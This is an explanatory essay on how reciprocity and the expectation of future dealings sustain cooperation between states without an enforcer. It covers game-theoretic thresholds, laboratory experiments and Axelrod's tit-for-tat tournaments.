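# Cooperation between states without a common government: reciprocity, the expectation of future dealings, and what happens when one side cannot be punished

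## The problem: keeping agreements when no one can enforce them

States make agreements with one another about trade, weapons, borders and money, but no government above them can make them keep their word. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, by which they mean the absence of a common government, not disorder. Inside a country, a firm that breaks a contract may end up in court, and officials will collect what it owes. A state that breaks a treaty usually faces only what its treaty partners can do in response.

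Many agreements between states hold even though no one can enforce them. Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, observes that anarchy does not usually lead to the war of everyone against everyone that the philosopher Thomas Hobbes expected among people without a sovereign. But whatever produces cooperation between states has to be compatible with self-help, meaning that each state looks after its own interests by its own means. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, contrasts arms races with arms control and trade wars with tariff truces, and asks why states cooperate in some cases and not in others.

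One influential answer is reciprocity, in which states respond to cooperation with cooperation and to cheating with cheating. On this view, a state keeps an agreement because it would lose more from reduced cooperation later than it would gain by breaking the agreement today.

### Cooperation and harmony

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) defines cooperation as governments changing their conduct to suit what others want, or what they expect others to want, in ways the others find helpful. This makes sense only where interests partly conflict and partly agree. Defection means breaking or withholding cooperation for one's own gain.

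When states' interests already agree, each helps the other by pursuing its own ends. Keohane calls this harmony, and it needs no negotiation, promises or enforcement. Oye's example is a government of convinced free-traders, which would open its markets whatever its neighbours did, because it thinks open markets benefit the country that opens them. If all governments thought this way, they wouldn't need trade treaties.

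Actual trade relations are different, even among friends. Cheaper imports benefit consumers but take business from some domestic industries. Those industries ask for protection, and governments often grant it, partly at the expense of foreign producers. The usual first result is what Keohane calls discord, in which each government regards the other's policy as an obstacle and holds the other responsible for it. If the two then make their policies more compatible, they have cooperated. Cooperation in this sense therefore requires conflict, or at least the prospect of it.

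The definition covers unspoken adjustments as well as signed treaties, and it covers adjustments that one side brought about with threats. Keohane holds that a dominant state and its followers can cooperate, and that the parties to a bargain need not gain equally from it.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Theorists of cooperation usually start with a simple game that isolates the difficulty. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and the prosecutor can convict them of a serious crime only if at least one confesses. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, each serves a moderate sentence. If both stay silent, each serves a short sentence for a lesser offence. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the other prisoner, and confessing counts as defecting.

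The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the standard letters for the four payoffs. T (temptation) goes to a side that defects alone, R (reward) to each side when both cooperate, P (punishment) to each side when both defect, and S (sucker) to a side that cooperates alone. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma whenever T > R > P > S. Common values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The following table applies them to two states, A and B, that have agreed to keep their tariffs low, with A's payoff first in each cell.

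| | B keeps the agreement | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the two states will deal with each other only once. If B keeps the agreement, A gets 3 by keeping it too and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by keeping the agreement and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both defect and get 1, though each could have had 3 if both had kept the agreement. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome from which neither side can gain by changing its own move alone.

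Promises do not help, because they don't change the payoffs. A court could change them by fining any defector, say, 3 points. Defecting against a cooperating partner would then earn 2 points instead of the 3 from cooperating, and defecting against another defector would earn −2 instead of 0. Both sides would cooperate, and neither would ever be fined. Any fine above 2 points would have the same effect. States under anarchy have no such court, and the theory of reciprocity is largely a search for a substitute.

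This result does not require malice or misunderstanding, because each side needs to know only its own payoffs to conclude that it should defect. An agreement can fail even when only one side is tempted to break it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant in which B would prefer to keep the agreement as long as A did, and wants to defect only to avoid being exploited. If B knows A's payoffs and knows that A is rational, B can work out that A will defect, and so B defects as well.

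When the game repeats, two states cannot do better by taking turns cheating each other than by cooperating steadily, because R (3) is larger than the average of T and S (2.5).

### Stag Hunt, Chicken and Deadlock

Not every conflict between states is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Changing the order of the four payoffs gives other games, with other obstacles to agreement.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Best outcome for a side | Worst outcome for a side |
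|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defecting alone | Cooperating alone |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | Mutual cooperation | Cooperating alone |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Defecting alone | Mutual defection |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Defecting alone | Cooperating alone |

In the Stag Hunt, a group of hunters has surrounded a stag. If they all hold their places, they eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes and the rest go hungry. A hunter wants to leave only if he suspects that someone else is about to. Japan and the members of NATO were in something like this position during the Cold War, when they tried through a committee called CoCom to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union. As Oye points out, a single supplier could defeat the embargo by selling a critical technology. A government that valued the embargo above its lost export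 sales had reason to comply as long as it trusted the others to comply. For a government that cared more about the sales, the same embargo was a Prisoner's Dilemma, and an outsider could not easily have told which kind of government it was.

Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but a collision is worse for both than the shame of swerving. The two sides in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had similar preferences. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to take its nuclear missiles out of Cuba, and each government wanted the other to back down, but nuclear war would have been worse for either than backing down itself. In a single round, fear of a collision favours cooperation. Oye argues that repetition may make cooperation harder, since a driver who expects more such contests has a reason to hold his course now and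 build a reputation for never swerving. A credible policy of answering each move in kind can offset this, because holding course would then lead to further collisions.

Deadlock differs from the other games in that at least one side prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In Oye's example, if Washington and Moscow had both preferred an arms race to arms control, conflict between them would have been inevitable. No other outcome would have been better for both, so they would have had nothing to cooperate about. An enforcer would not have helped, because the court in the tariff example worked by protecting a bargain that both states wanted, and in Deadlock there is no such bargain.

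Following the political scientist Harrison Wagner, Oye argues that anyone who sees conflict should first suspect Deadlock, before asking why the parties missed a chance to cooperate, and should first suspect harmony when states act together. A treaty that both parties keep for decades is therefore weak evidence about reciprocity unless each of them could have gained by breaking it.

### Where the theory came from

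The Prisoner's Dilemma dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The players did not settle into constant defection, which is the game's equilibrium. John Nash, after whom this kind of equilibrium is named, replied that the result did not show defection to be irrational in a game played once. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

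Scholars of world politics later used the game to study when anarchy would matter less. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, began with the problem that measures to make one state safer tend to make others less safe. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain little by exploiting others and lose little by being exploited, when mutual cooperation brings large gains and mutual defection harms both sides, and when each side expects the other to cooperate.

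In *The emergence of cooperation among egoists* (1981), the American political scientist Robert Axelrod asked under what conditions self-interested individuals will cooperate without a central authority. He modelled a population whose members play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly in pairs. A simple strategy of reciprocity had won both of the computer tournaments of the repeated game that he ran in 1980. He brought this work together in his 1984 book, *The Evolution of Cooperation*.

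Keohane's *After Hegemony*, published the same year, addressed a more immediate worry. The United States had overseen the building of the economic order after 1945, but its lead was shrinking, and some theorists expected cooperation to decline with it. Keohane replied that states with enough shared interests could keep cooperating without a dominant power, helped by the international rules and institutions they already had.

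A symposium in the October 1985 issue of *World Politics* brought these lines of work together. Oye wrote one of the introductory essays, and Axelrod and Keohane wrote the conclusion. The symposium also included six case studies, three on security and three on economics, on subjects ranging from the outbreak of war in 1914 to the rescheduling of sovereign debts. The contributors used three factors to explain why cooperation succeeded or failed.

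Oye's account begins with the payoffs. Their order determines which game the states are playing, and if the game repeats, their size matters too. Cooperation is likelier the further the payoff for mutual cooperation (R) lies above the payoff for mutual defection (P), and the smaller the gap between the payoffs for exploiting the other side (T) and for being exploited (S). Governments can change these payoffs. A state that buys defensive weapons instead of offensive ones has less to gain from a surprise attack, so the other side has less to fear. A state that stations troops on an ally's threatened border would lose more by deserting the ally, but it also gives the ally more room to exploit it.

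The shadow of the future is how much expected later dealings influence a decision now. If two governments deal with each other only once, nothing offsets the temptation to defect. If they expect to meet again, each has to weigh the gain from defecting now against the cooperation it may lose later. Governments differ in how much they care about the future, and Oye suggests that leaders in their final term care less about it than leaders who hope for re-election.

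Cooperation becomes harder as the number of players grows. With more parties, it is harder to identify a common interest and negotiate over it, and more likely that at least one of them is short-sighted or too weak at home to carry out a policy of reciprocity. Oye contrasts the two governments that had to find a way out of the Cuban missile crisis with the many that would have had to do so in 1914. Punishment also becomes harder to target. Retaliation between two players hits only the cheat, but among twenty it may hit everyone, and the innocent may then defect too. The alliances of 1914 had this problem, because retaliating against one member in effect meant retaliating against all of them.

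Early critics of the approach included Joanne Gowa, who reviewed Axelrod's book in International Organization (1986). She thought that relations between states were less anarchic, and states less egoistic, than in his game, and that he paid too little attention to what happens inside states. She still considered the work highly significant for the field.

### Specific and diffuse reciprocity

Writers have used "reciprocity" to mean different things, and Keohane sorted out these uses in the same issue of the journal. Peeler (2018) explains in *Trump, Reciprocity, and the Liberal International Order* that Keohane's general concept has two elements, equivalence and contingency. Equivalence means that what a state gives back is roughly equal to what it received. Contingency means that it returns good only for good, and bad for bad.

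In specific reciprocity, named partners exchange items of equal value in a definite sequence. For example, one country cuts a tariff because another has just done so, or one side scraps some of its weapons in response to cuts by the other. The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma models this kind of exchange.

In diffuse reciprocity, the partners are a group, their exchanges need not be equal at any given moment, and a state that does its part may benefit later, from a different member. Peeler's example is unconditional most-favoured-nation status in the World Trade Organization, under which a member that lowers a tariff for one member lowers it for all. Keohane notes that cooperation then depends less on any single partner's behaviour than on whether the group continues to function. It also depends more on a sense of obligation.

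Keohane thought that neither kind of reciprocity was perfect. Specific reciprocity requires the partners to agree on what counts as equal and what counts as cheating. During the détente of the 1970s, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different views, according to Oye, of what would violate their statement of basic principles. Diffuse reciprocity avoids constant bookkeeping, but it leaves more room for a member to enjoy what the others provide and contribute little. *Who owes whom, how much, and when?* (2002) treats the two as opposite poles and criticises scholars for recognising hardly anything else.

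Reciprocity of either kind may work well in a model even if states don't often practise it. *Reciprocity in International Studies* (Crescenzi, Best and Kwon, 2010) recalls a puzzle that the political scientist Dina Zinnes raised in 1980: reciprocal strategies succeed in theory and in the laboratory, but the evidence that governments use them is mixed.

The theory also assumes that each side can hurt the other by withdrawing cooperation. In the tariff example, a state that provokes lasting retaliation falls from 3 points a round to 1. If a state were so much stronger than its partner that retaliation lowered its payoff little or not at all, why would it keep its agreements?

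## How repeated dealings make cooperation pay

In the tariff example, a court that fined every defector more than 2 points would have made both states keep their agreement. If the two states expect to keep trading, the prospect of losing later cooperation can deter defection as the fine would. Whether that loss is large enough depends on the payoffs and on how much future payoffs count relative to present ones.

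Game theorists measure how much the future matters with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one point in the next round. It depends on both a player's patience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a government values a point next year at 0.9 of a point today, and thinks there is an 80% chance that the two states will still be trading then, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. A point two rounds away is worth δ², a point three rounds away δ³, and so on. The sum 1 + δ + δ² + … equals 1/(1 − δ), so 3 points in every round are worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. At δ = 0.8, that is 15 points.

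### The threshold for cooperation

Suppose B follows a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger: it cooperates until A defects once, and then defects for ever. If A always cooperates, it gets R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ). If A defects now, it gets T once. B never cooperates again, so A's best course from then on is to defect as well, and it gets P in every later round. The total is T + δP/(1 − δ). A does at least as well by keeping the agreement if

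R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP. Collecting the terms in δ then gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the standard payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1), the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5. The numerator is A's gain from cheating once, and the denominator is that gain plus R − P, A's loss in each round of punishment. A bigger temptation therefore raises the threshold. The threshold also climbs towards 1 as P approaches R, because retaliation then hurts A less.

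If defection does not pay in the first round, A gains nothing by waiting to defect later, because the future looks the same from every round. B's threat of punishment is also credible, because once both sides are defecting, neither can do better by cooperating alone.

Tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, punishes more lightly. A defector can end the punishment by cooperating for one round and accepting S. That makes a new plan possible, in which A alternates between defecting and cooperating and collects T, S, T, S and so on. Over each pair of rounds A gets T + δS, where steady cooperation would have given it R + δR. Cooperation is at least as good only if

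δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S),

which is 2/3 with the standard payoffs. In other words, A gains 2 points by defecting and gives up 3 points in the next round to make peace, so the next round has to count for at least two-thirds as much as this one. The table gives the total value of each plan to A.

| A's plan | δ = 0.4 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 5.0 | 7.5 | 15.0 |
| Always defect, against either strategy | 5.7 | 6.5 | 9.0 |
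| Alternate, against tit-for-tat | 6.0 | 7.8 | 13.9 |

At δ = 0.6, A would keep to the agreement against grim trigger but not against tit-for-tat. The gap between the two thresholds varies with the payoffs. In the experiment reported in *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021), cooperation was a best reply to grim trigger when δ was at least 0.5, but would have been a best reply to tit-for-tat only when δ was at least 0.75.

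### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

The argument so far assumes that there may always be another round. Suppose instead that both states know their dealings will end after exactly ten rounds. In round ten there is no later cooperation to lose, so both defect. Both can foresee this in round nine, and since nothing they do then will change what happens in round ten, they defect in round nine too. The same reasoning applies to round eight and so on back to the first round. This reasoning, called backward induction, leaves mutual defection in every round as the only equilibrium.

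Backward induction starts from a known last round, so it cannot begin when the end is uncertain. If there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, no round is certain to be the last, and a defector always risks losing future cooperation. For this reason, Oye thinks the objection from backward induction has limited importance in world politics. Any series of dealings ends eventually, but governments do not usually know when.

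Backward induction also relies on each side being sure that the other will reason the same way. Against an opponent certain to play grim trigger, the best plan in a ten-round game would be to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last. Even some chance of meeting such an opponent can make early cooperation worthwhile. James Andreoni and John Miller tested a version of this in 1993, as Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko recount in the 2026 version of *Facing the Grim Truth*. They told subjects the probability of facing a computer that played tit-for-tat, and cooperation rose with that probability, although everyone knew how long the game would last.

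Whether repeated play sustains cooperation depends on what the players know about when it will end. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play with the same 5, 3, 1 and 0 payoffs for up to 15 rounds. The models were not told which round would be the last, and they kept cooperating in roughly nine out of ten valid moves through round 15. If they had known that round 15 was the last, constant defection would have been the only equilibrium.

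### Many outcomes besides cooperation

A δ above the threshold makes steady cooperation possible, along with many other outcomes. A player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can always defect and get at least P, which is 1 point a round with the standard payoffs, whatever the other side does. The folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it, is that if both sides are patient enough, any pair of average payoffs the game can produce can arise in equilibrium, as long as each side gets more than this minimum.

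The idea of the proof, for the Prisoner's Dilemma, is that the two sides settle on a pattern of moves and each answers any departure from it with permanent defection. The pattern might be steady cooperation, or it might be lopsided. Suppose A and B cooperate for two rounds, and in every third round A defects while B cooperates. A averages about 3.7 points a round and B averages 2. B would prefer equal treatment, but refusing would leave it with 1 point a round, so a patient B accepts. Permanent mutual defection, with 1 point each per round, is an equilibrium at any δ.

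The theory explains how cooperation can last without an enforcer, but it doesn't predict whether cooperation will happen or how the parties will divide the gains. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, quote the economist Jean Tirole, who called the number of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". They and other economists have run experiments partly to find out which equilibria people reach.

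### When the shadow of the future is effective

In their conclusion to the 1985 *World Politics* symposium, Axelrod and Keohane list four conditions that help the shadow of the future promote cooperation: long time horizons, regular stakes, reliable information about the other parties' actions, and quick feedback when those actions change. The threshold calculation gives a rough idea of how much each condition matters.

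The longer two states expect to keep dealing with each other, the higher δ is. If δ reflects only the chance of another round, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), which is two at δ = 0.5 and ten at δ = 0.9. With the standard payoffs, the later losses from a defection are worth 2δ/(1 − δ) points. They equal the 2-point gain from defecting at δ = 0.5 and rise to 18 points at δ = 0.9.

Regular stakes matter because the gain from defecting in a very large round can exceed all the losses that follow. At δ = 0.8, a defector in an ordinary round gains 2 points and loses 8 later. If the payoffs in one round are five times as large, defecting in that round gains 10 points, and the later loss is still only 8. A state that has kept its word for years might then break it. Oye cites a remedy from Axelrod and the economist Thomas Schelling, which is to spread a large exchange over time. If the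 parties divide it into five equal instalments, a cheat gains only 2 points before the other side can respond.

A government cannot punish a defection it does not detect. At δ = 0.6, defecting gains 2 points and, if detected, loses 3 later, so a government gains on average by cheating if the chance of detection is below two-thirds. Oye's examples are indirect export subsidies and violations of arms control agreements, both of which governments may fail to notice. Sometimes governments see the conduct but disagree about what it is, as when the European Community and the United States differed over whether support for a domestic industry amounted to a hidden export subsidy.

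Slow feedback lets a defector collect T several times before the punishment starts. If B takes two rounds to respond, δ² has to reach 0.5, so δ must be about 0.71. If B takes three rounds, δ must be about 0.79. Domestic interests in the responding state may cause some of the delay. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even in response to a rival's move, and that industries competing with imports tend to resist lower barriers even when another country has lowered its own.

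All these calculations use the same four payoffs in every round. Oye treats it as a separate condition that what happens in one round must not change the later game much, and he considers this quite restrictive in practice. Decisions about yearly military budgets roughly meet the condition, but a surprise attack that could cripple the other side does not. Devaluation under the gold-exchange standard also failed to meet it, because governments held one another's currencies as reserves and a devaluation could suddenly cut the value of another state's reserves.

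### Tests in the laboratory

Experimenters cannot make people play for ever, but they can end each game at random. After every round, a die or a computer determines whether play continues, with a probability the players know. This probability serves as δ. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced the method in 1978. As δ rose from about 0.1 to 0.9 in their experiment, the share of subjects who cooperated in the first round rose only from 19% to 36%. In their next study, in 1983, the share was 18% at the lowest δ, 37% at 0.5 and 29% at the highest. But their subjects played only one game at each δ, against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to the points they earned.

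In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Pedro Dal Bó corrected these problems in an experiment with 390 students in Los Angeles. They played one another for money, and no two met in more than one game. In half the sessions, a four-sided die decided after each round whether the game continued, with the probability of continuing, δ, set at 0, 0.5 or 0.75. In the other half, games had a fixed length of one, two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the random games. Dal Bó could therefore separate the effect of open-ended play from the effect of playing longer.

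Students cooperated about 9% of the time when δ was 0, 27% when it was 0.5 and 37% when it was 0.75, excluding the first three games each student played at each δ. Cooperation rates by round followed a different pattern in the fixed-length games.

| Type of game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, δ = 0.75 | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Exactly four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

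By the last round of the four-round games, students cooperated about as rarely as in single-round games. They also cooperated less from the start than in games whose length varied but averaged four rounds. Some students still cooperated in the early rounds, which strict backward induction would rule out, but the differences were in the direction the theory predicts.

Dal Bó also tested the threshold, using two similar sets of payoffs. The formula puts the threshold at about 0.54 for the first set and 0.45 for the second, so at δ = 0.5 mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium only with the second. Both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with the second set and in 3% with the first. This is good evidence that the details of the payoffs matter as the theory says, although cooperation was still far from general with the second set.

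Dal Bó and Fréchette later combined the data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 subjects and 32 combinations of payoffs and δ. Experience explained much of the difference from the early studies. For one set of payoffs, they estimate that raising δ from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases first-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a subject's first game. By the fifteenth game, the same change increases it from 20% to 81%. People seem to learn by playing how much the expected length of a game matters, and in short games they largely learn to defect.

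### Why cooperation can be possible and still rare

In the combined data, 14% of subjects cooperated at the start of their seventh game when δ was too low for cooperation to be an equilibrium, compared with 49% when δ was high enough. Even among the games where δ was high enough, some produced hardly any cooperation.

The most likely reason is that players do not know what the other side will do. A can use the threshold of 0.5 to decide whether to cooperate with a partner who follows grim trigger. But B might always defect, and then A gets less by cooperating in the first round than by defecting. The totals below are for the whole repeated game with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.6, with A's total first in each cell.

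| | B follows grim trigger | B always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows grim trigger** | 7.5, 7.5 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **A always defects** | 6.5, 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |

Repetition has turned the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which each side wants to cooperate if the other will and defect if the other won't. At δ = 0.6, if A thinks B is equally likely to follow either strategy, A expects 4.5 points whichever it chooses. A would do better to cooperate if δ were higher and to defect if it were lower. Game theorists call cooperation risk-dominant when it is the best reply to such a fifty-fifty guess. The sucker's payoff, S, matters here because it determines how much A loses by trusting a defector, though it does not affect the grim-trigger threshold.

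For A to cooperate, it must be at least 69% confident that B will cooperate when δ = 0.55, 50% when δ = 0.6, and only 14% when δ = 0.8. Just above the grim-trigger threshold, then, a state that would honour an agreement with a reliable partner could still defect because it is not sure enough that its actual partner is reliable.

The experiments broadly agree. In the seventh game, 16% of subjects opened with cooperation when it was not risk-dominant and 56% did when it was. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium but was not risk-dominant, Dal Bó and Fréchette find it about as rare as in games with only one round. Cooperation can remain uncommon even when it is risk-dominant. Three treatments in their data had a δ of 0.875. In one, cooperation was risk-dominant from δ = 0.4, and 86% of subjects opened with it. In the other two, it was risk-dominant from δ = 0.8, and about a third did, though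 each of those treatments had only 20 subjects.

Players' expectations also change with experience. In the combined data, subjects whose last partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to do the same, even though they were probably facing someone new. Two groups with the same payoffs and the same δ could therefore come to cooperate at different rates because of whom their members happened to meet early on.

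Most experiments record only moves, so researchers have to guess at the beliefs behind them. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) uses data from 394 Purdue University students who also reported their beliefs. Each student played 25 games at δ = 0.75, with payoffs that always allowed cooperation as an equilibrium. Before each game they chose one of ten strategies to play for them, and in the first and last games they also said which strategies they expected others to choose. Gill and Rosokha point out that a student may always defect either because she expects others to choose at random or because she expects them to defect too. Their earlier analysis of the same students found that meeting a cooperative opponent made students more optimistic about others and more cooperative afterwards.

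Duffy and colleagues removed all uncertainty about the other player. Their subjects, 100 students and 149 online workers in the United States, played 24 games against a computer that they knew followed grim trigger, and they saw its next move before making their own. The best plan was to cooperate throughout if δ was above 0.5 and to defect throughout if it was below. Among the students, first-round cooperation rose from 9.5% at δ = 0.1 to 76% at δ = 0.7. Using the Dal Bó and Fréchette estimates, the researchers calculate that among inexperienced people playing each other, it would have risen only from about 46% to 56% over the same range. Much of the weak response to δ in ordinary experiments thus seems to come from doubt about the other player.

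Besides doubt, the students' own mistakes were an obstacle. At δ = 0.4, where defection earned more, more than half still opened with cooperation. Only 2 of the 100 students made the best choice in every round of every game. About half cooperated at least once after setting off the computer's permanent defection, when cooperating could only lose them points. Others cooperated for a while and then defected, apparently because they guessed that the game was about to end, and this became more common with experience. Only 3% of a further group of students, who played games with higher values of δ in 2025, played perfectly. Governments have a harder problem than these students, since nobody tells them δ, the payoffs or the other side's strategy.

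Simple learning programs can cooperate less than people do. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people playing each other with programs playing each other. The programs used Q-learning, a method of finding by trial and error which moves bring the highest long-run payoff. The comparison covered four values of δ (from 0.5 to 0.95) and three of R. With the standard settings, people cooperated more in all twelve combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. When δ and R were both low, the programs never cooperated. But the result depends on how the programs learn, since programs that tried more random moves cooperated more than people when δ and R were both very high.

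The theory holds that people cooperate because they expect punishment if they don't. Confirming it therefore requires evidence that players punish defection, not only that they cooperate more when δ is higher. Dal Bó and Fréchette reviewed 17 treatments for which researchers had estimated players' strategies or asked for them directly. In 15 of the 17, most of the play fitted three strategies: always defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Unconditional cooperation, which leaves every defection unpunished, was rare in nearly all the treatments.

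## Tit-for-tat and the strategies that compete with it

No strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma is best against every opponent. Cooperating is better than defecting against grim trigger if δ is high enough, but never against a partner who always defects. A player who does not know what kind of partner it will meet needs a strategy that does reasonably well against many kinds, and around 1980 Axelrod tried to find one.

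### Axelrod's tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) describes a computer tournament for which Axelrod asked specialists in the game to write programs that would play it. They submitted fourteen. Each program played a 200-round match against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with the standard payoffs. Axelrod ranked the programs by total points. Two programs that always cooperated would get 600 points each from a match, and two that always defected would get 200 each.

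Tit-for-tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and came first, with an average of 504 points a match. The random program came last with 276. Axelrod called an entry nice if it never defected first, at least until the last few moves. The eight nice entries took the top eight places, and the lowest of them averaged 472 points, compared with 401 for the best of the others.

Tit-for-tat won the tournament without outscoring any opponent in a match. It defects only after the other side has defected, so it always finishes a match level or slightly behind. Its total score was high because it cooperated almost without interruption with the other nice programs, and few opponents could gain much by exploiting it.

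Axelrod then published the results and invited entries for a second tournament. *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) reports that tit-for-tat won again, although the 62 entrants could design their programs with the lessons of the first tournament in mind. This time they did not know how long a match would last. Axelrod drew the lengths at random, giving each move a 0.346% chance of being the last, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.997.

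Axelrod attributed tit-for-tat's success to four traits. It is nice, meaning that it never defects first, which keeps it out of needless conflict. It retaliates, so the other side does not gain by continuing to defect. It forgives, which lets the two return to cooperation. It is also clear, so an opponent can soon work out how it responds and adjust.

Grim trigger is nice and retaliates but never forgives. It placed 7th of 14 in the first tournament and 52nd of 62 in the second, the worst result of the 39 nice entries. Theory gives reason to expect better, because no other strategy can sustain cooperation at a lower δ. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, explains that the threat of permanent defection deters only opponents who know about it in advance. Programs that tested their opponents with an occasional defection triggered the punishment, and both sides then scored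 badly for the rest of the match.

### How far the result holds

In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Amnon Rapoport (not Anatol), Seale and Colman (2015) used the match scores from the first tournament to work out which programs would have won under different rules. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, sent the winner of each group to a final, and repeated this for all 756,756 possible divisions. Tit-for-tat won only 11% of these tournaments, while a program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi won 30%.

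The likely reason is that Tideman and Chieruzzi's program defected in the last two rounds. It beat tit-for-tat by 600 points to 595, exactly the score if both cooperate for 198 rounds and the program then defects twice. Everyone knew that a match had 200 rounds, so the program could first defect when tit-for-tat had only one round left to respond. Without such late defections, nice programs get 600 points each from one another, so a few points decide a final between them. The result is better evidence about the effect of a known last round than about tit-for-tat in open-ended dealings.

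Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, and tit-for-tat came last with no wins, because it can never finish ahead of its opponent. Counting wins makes sense only if a player cares about being ahead. Trading partners may care mostly about their own gains, but military rivals may well care about the gap between them, and never finishing ahead would then be a drawback. If the temptation to defect were large enough, a single defection could wipe out everything tit-for-tat had gained from a long run of cooperation, and Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that it might then lose.

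*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check of Axelrod's result. The code of the first tournament is lost, but the Fortran programs from the second survive. The researchers got them running again and replayed the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the replays, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had come third in 1980, won 31%. Borufsen's program plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways of breaking out of mutual retaliation, and every 25 moves it checks whether the opponent seems random or mostly defects. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so different random numbers could have given him a different winner.

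The field also favoured tit-for-tat. Entrants knew that it had won before, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated readily with it, so the average program cooperated on 75% of its moves. When Knight and colleagues added one to four newer strategies to this field, tit-for-tat still won between 61% and 85% of the time. But in a field of 272 strategies, the highest-ranked 1980 entry was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Most of the strategies above it had been trained by computer, and they did well partly by exploiting weak opponents.

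The top strategies in the larger field have a different set of traits. They are slightly envious, meaning that they try not to fall behind. They are nice when errors are rare or games are long, return both cooperation and defection, and become more generous when errors are common. They can be complicated, and they adapt to how cooperative the other players are. Like the strategies Axelrod described, they retaliate and forgive, but their niceness is conditional, and clarity looks less important than he thought, at least among programs. Axelrod wrote in 2000 that good advice depends on the exact conditions in which a player will use it.

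### What one misread move does

In Axelrod's tournaments every program knew exactly what its opponent had just done, but governments often lack this information. Suppose two governments, A and B, both play tit-for-tat and have cooperated for two rounds. In round 3 B cooperates again, but A mistakenly believes that B has defected. A therefore defects in round 4, while B cooperates because A cooperated in round 3. In round 5 B defects in retaliation, and A cooperates because B cooperated in round 4. They continue to take turns retaliating, each believing that the other defected first, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they would earn by both cooperating.

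Another mistake may end the feud or make it worse. If A misses one of B's defections, both cooperate again. If B instead mistakes A's cooperation for defection, both defect until one of them makes another mistake. When both sides are equally prone to error, two tit-for-tat players spend, in the long run, a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in one-sided defection. Each averages 2.25 points a round, the same as if both chose every move by tossing a coin. Two grim-trigger players do worse, since one misread move leaves them both defecting for good.

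Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund argued for two strategies that recover better from mistakes: generous tit-for-tat in 1992 and win-stay, lose-shift in 1993. The table shows how pairs of players respond to the same mistake, with C for cooperation, D for defection and A's move listed first.

| Round | Tit-for-tat | Generous tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (A misreads B's move) | C, C | C, C | C, C |
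| 4 | D, C | D, C | D, C |
| 5 | C, D | C, C (B forgives) | D, D |
| 6 | D, C | C, C | C, C |
| 7 | C, D | C, C | C, C |

Generous tit-for-tat copies the other side's last move but randomly forgives some defections. If it forgives one defection in ten, a misread move leads on average to nine retaliations before cooperation resumes. If it forgives one in three, the average is two.

More forgiveness would end feuds sooner, but it would also encourage defection. With the standard payoffs, a partner who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points at first and loses 3 in the next round unless the other side forgives. If the next round counts as much as this one, the partner comes out ahead on average when the chance of forgiveness exceeds one in three. At δ = 0.8 the threshold falls to one in six, so the less the next round counts, the less often a player can forgive without rewarding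 defection.

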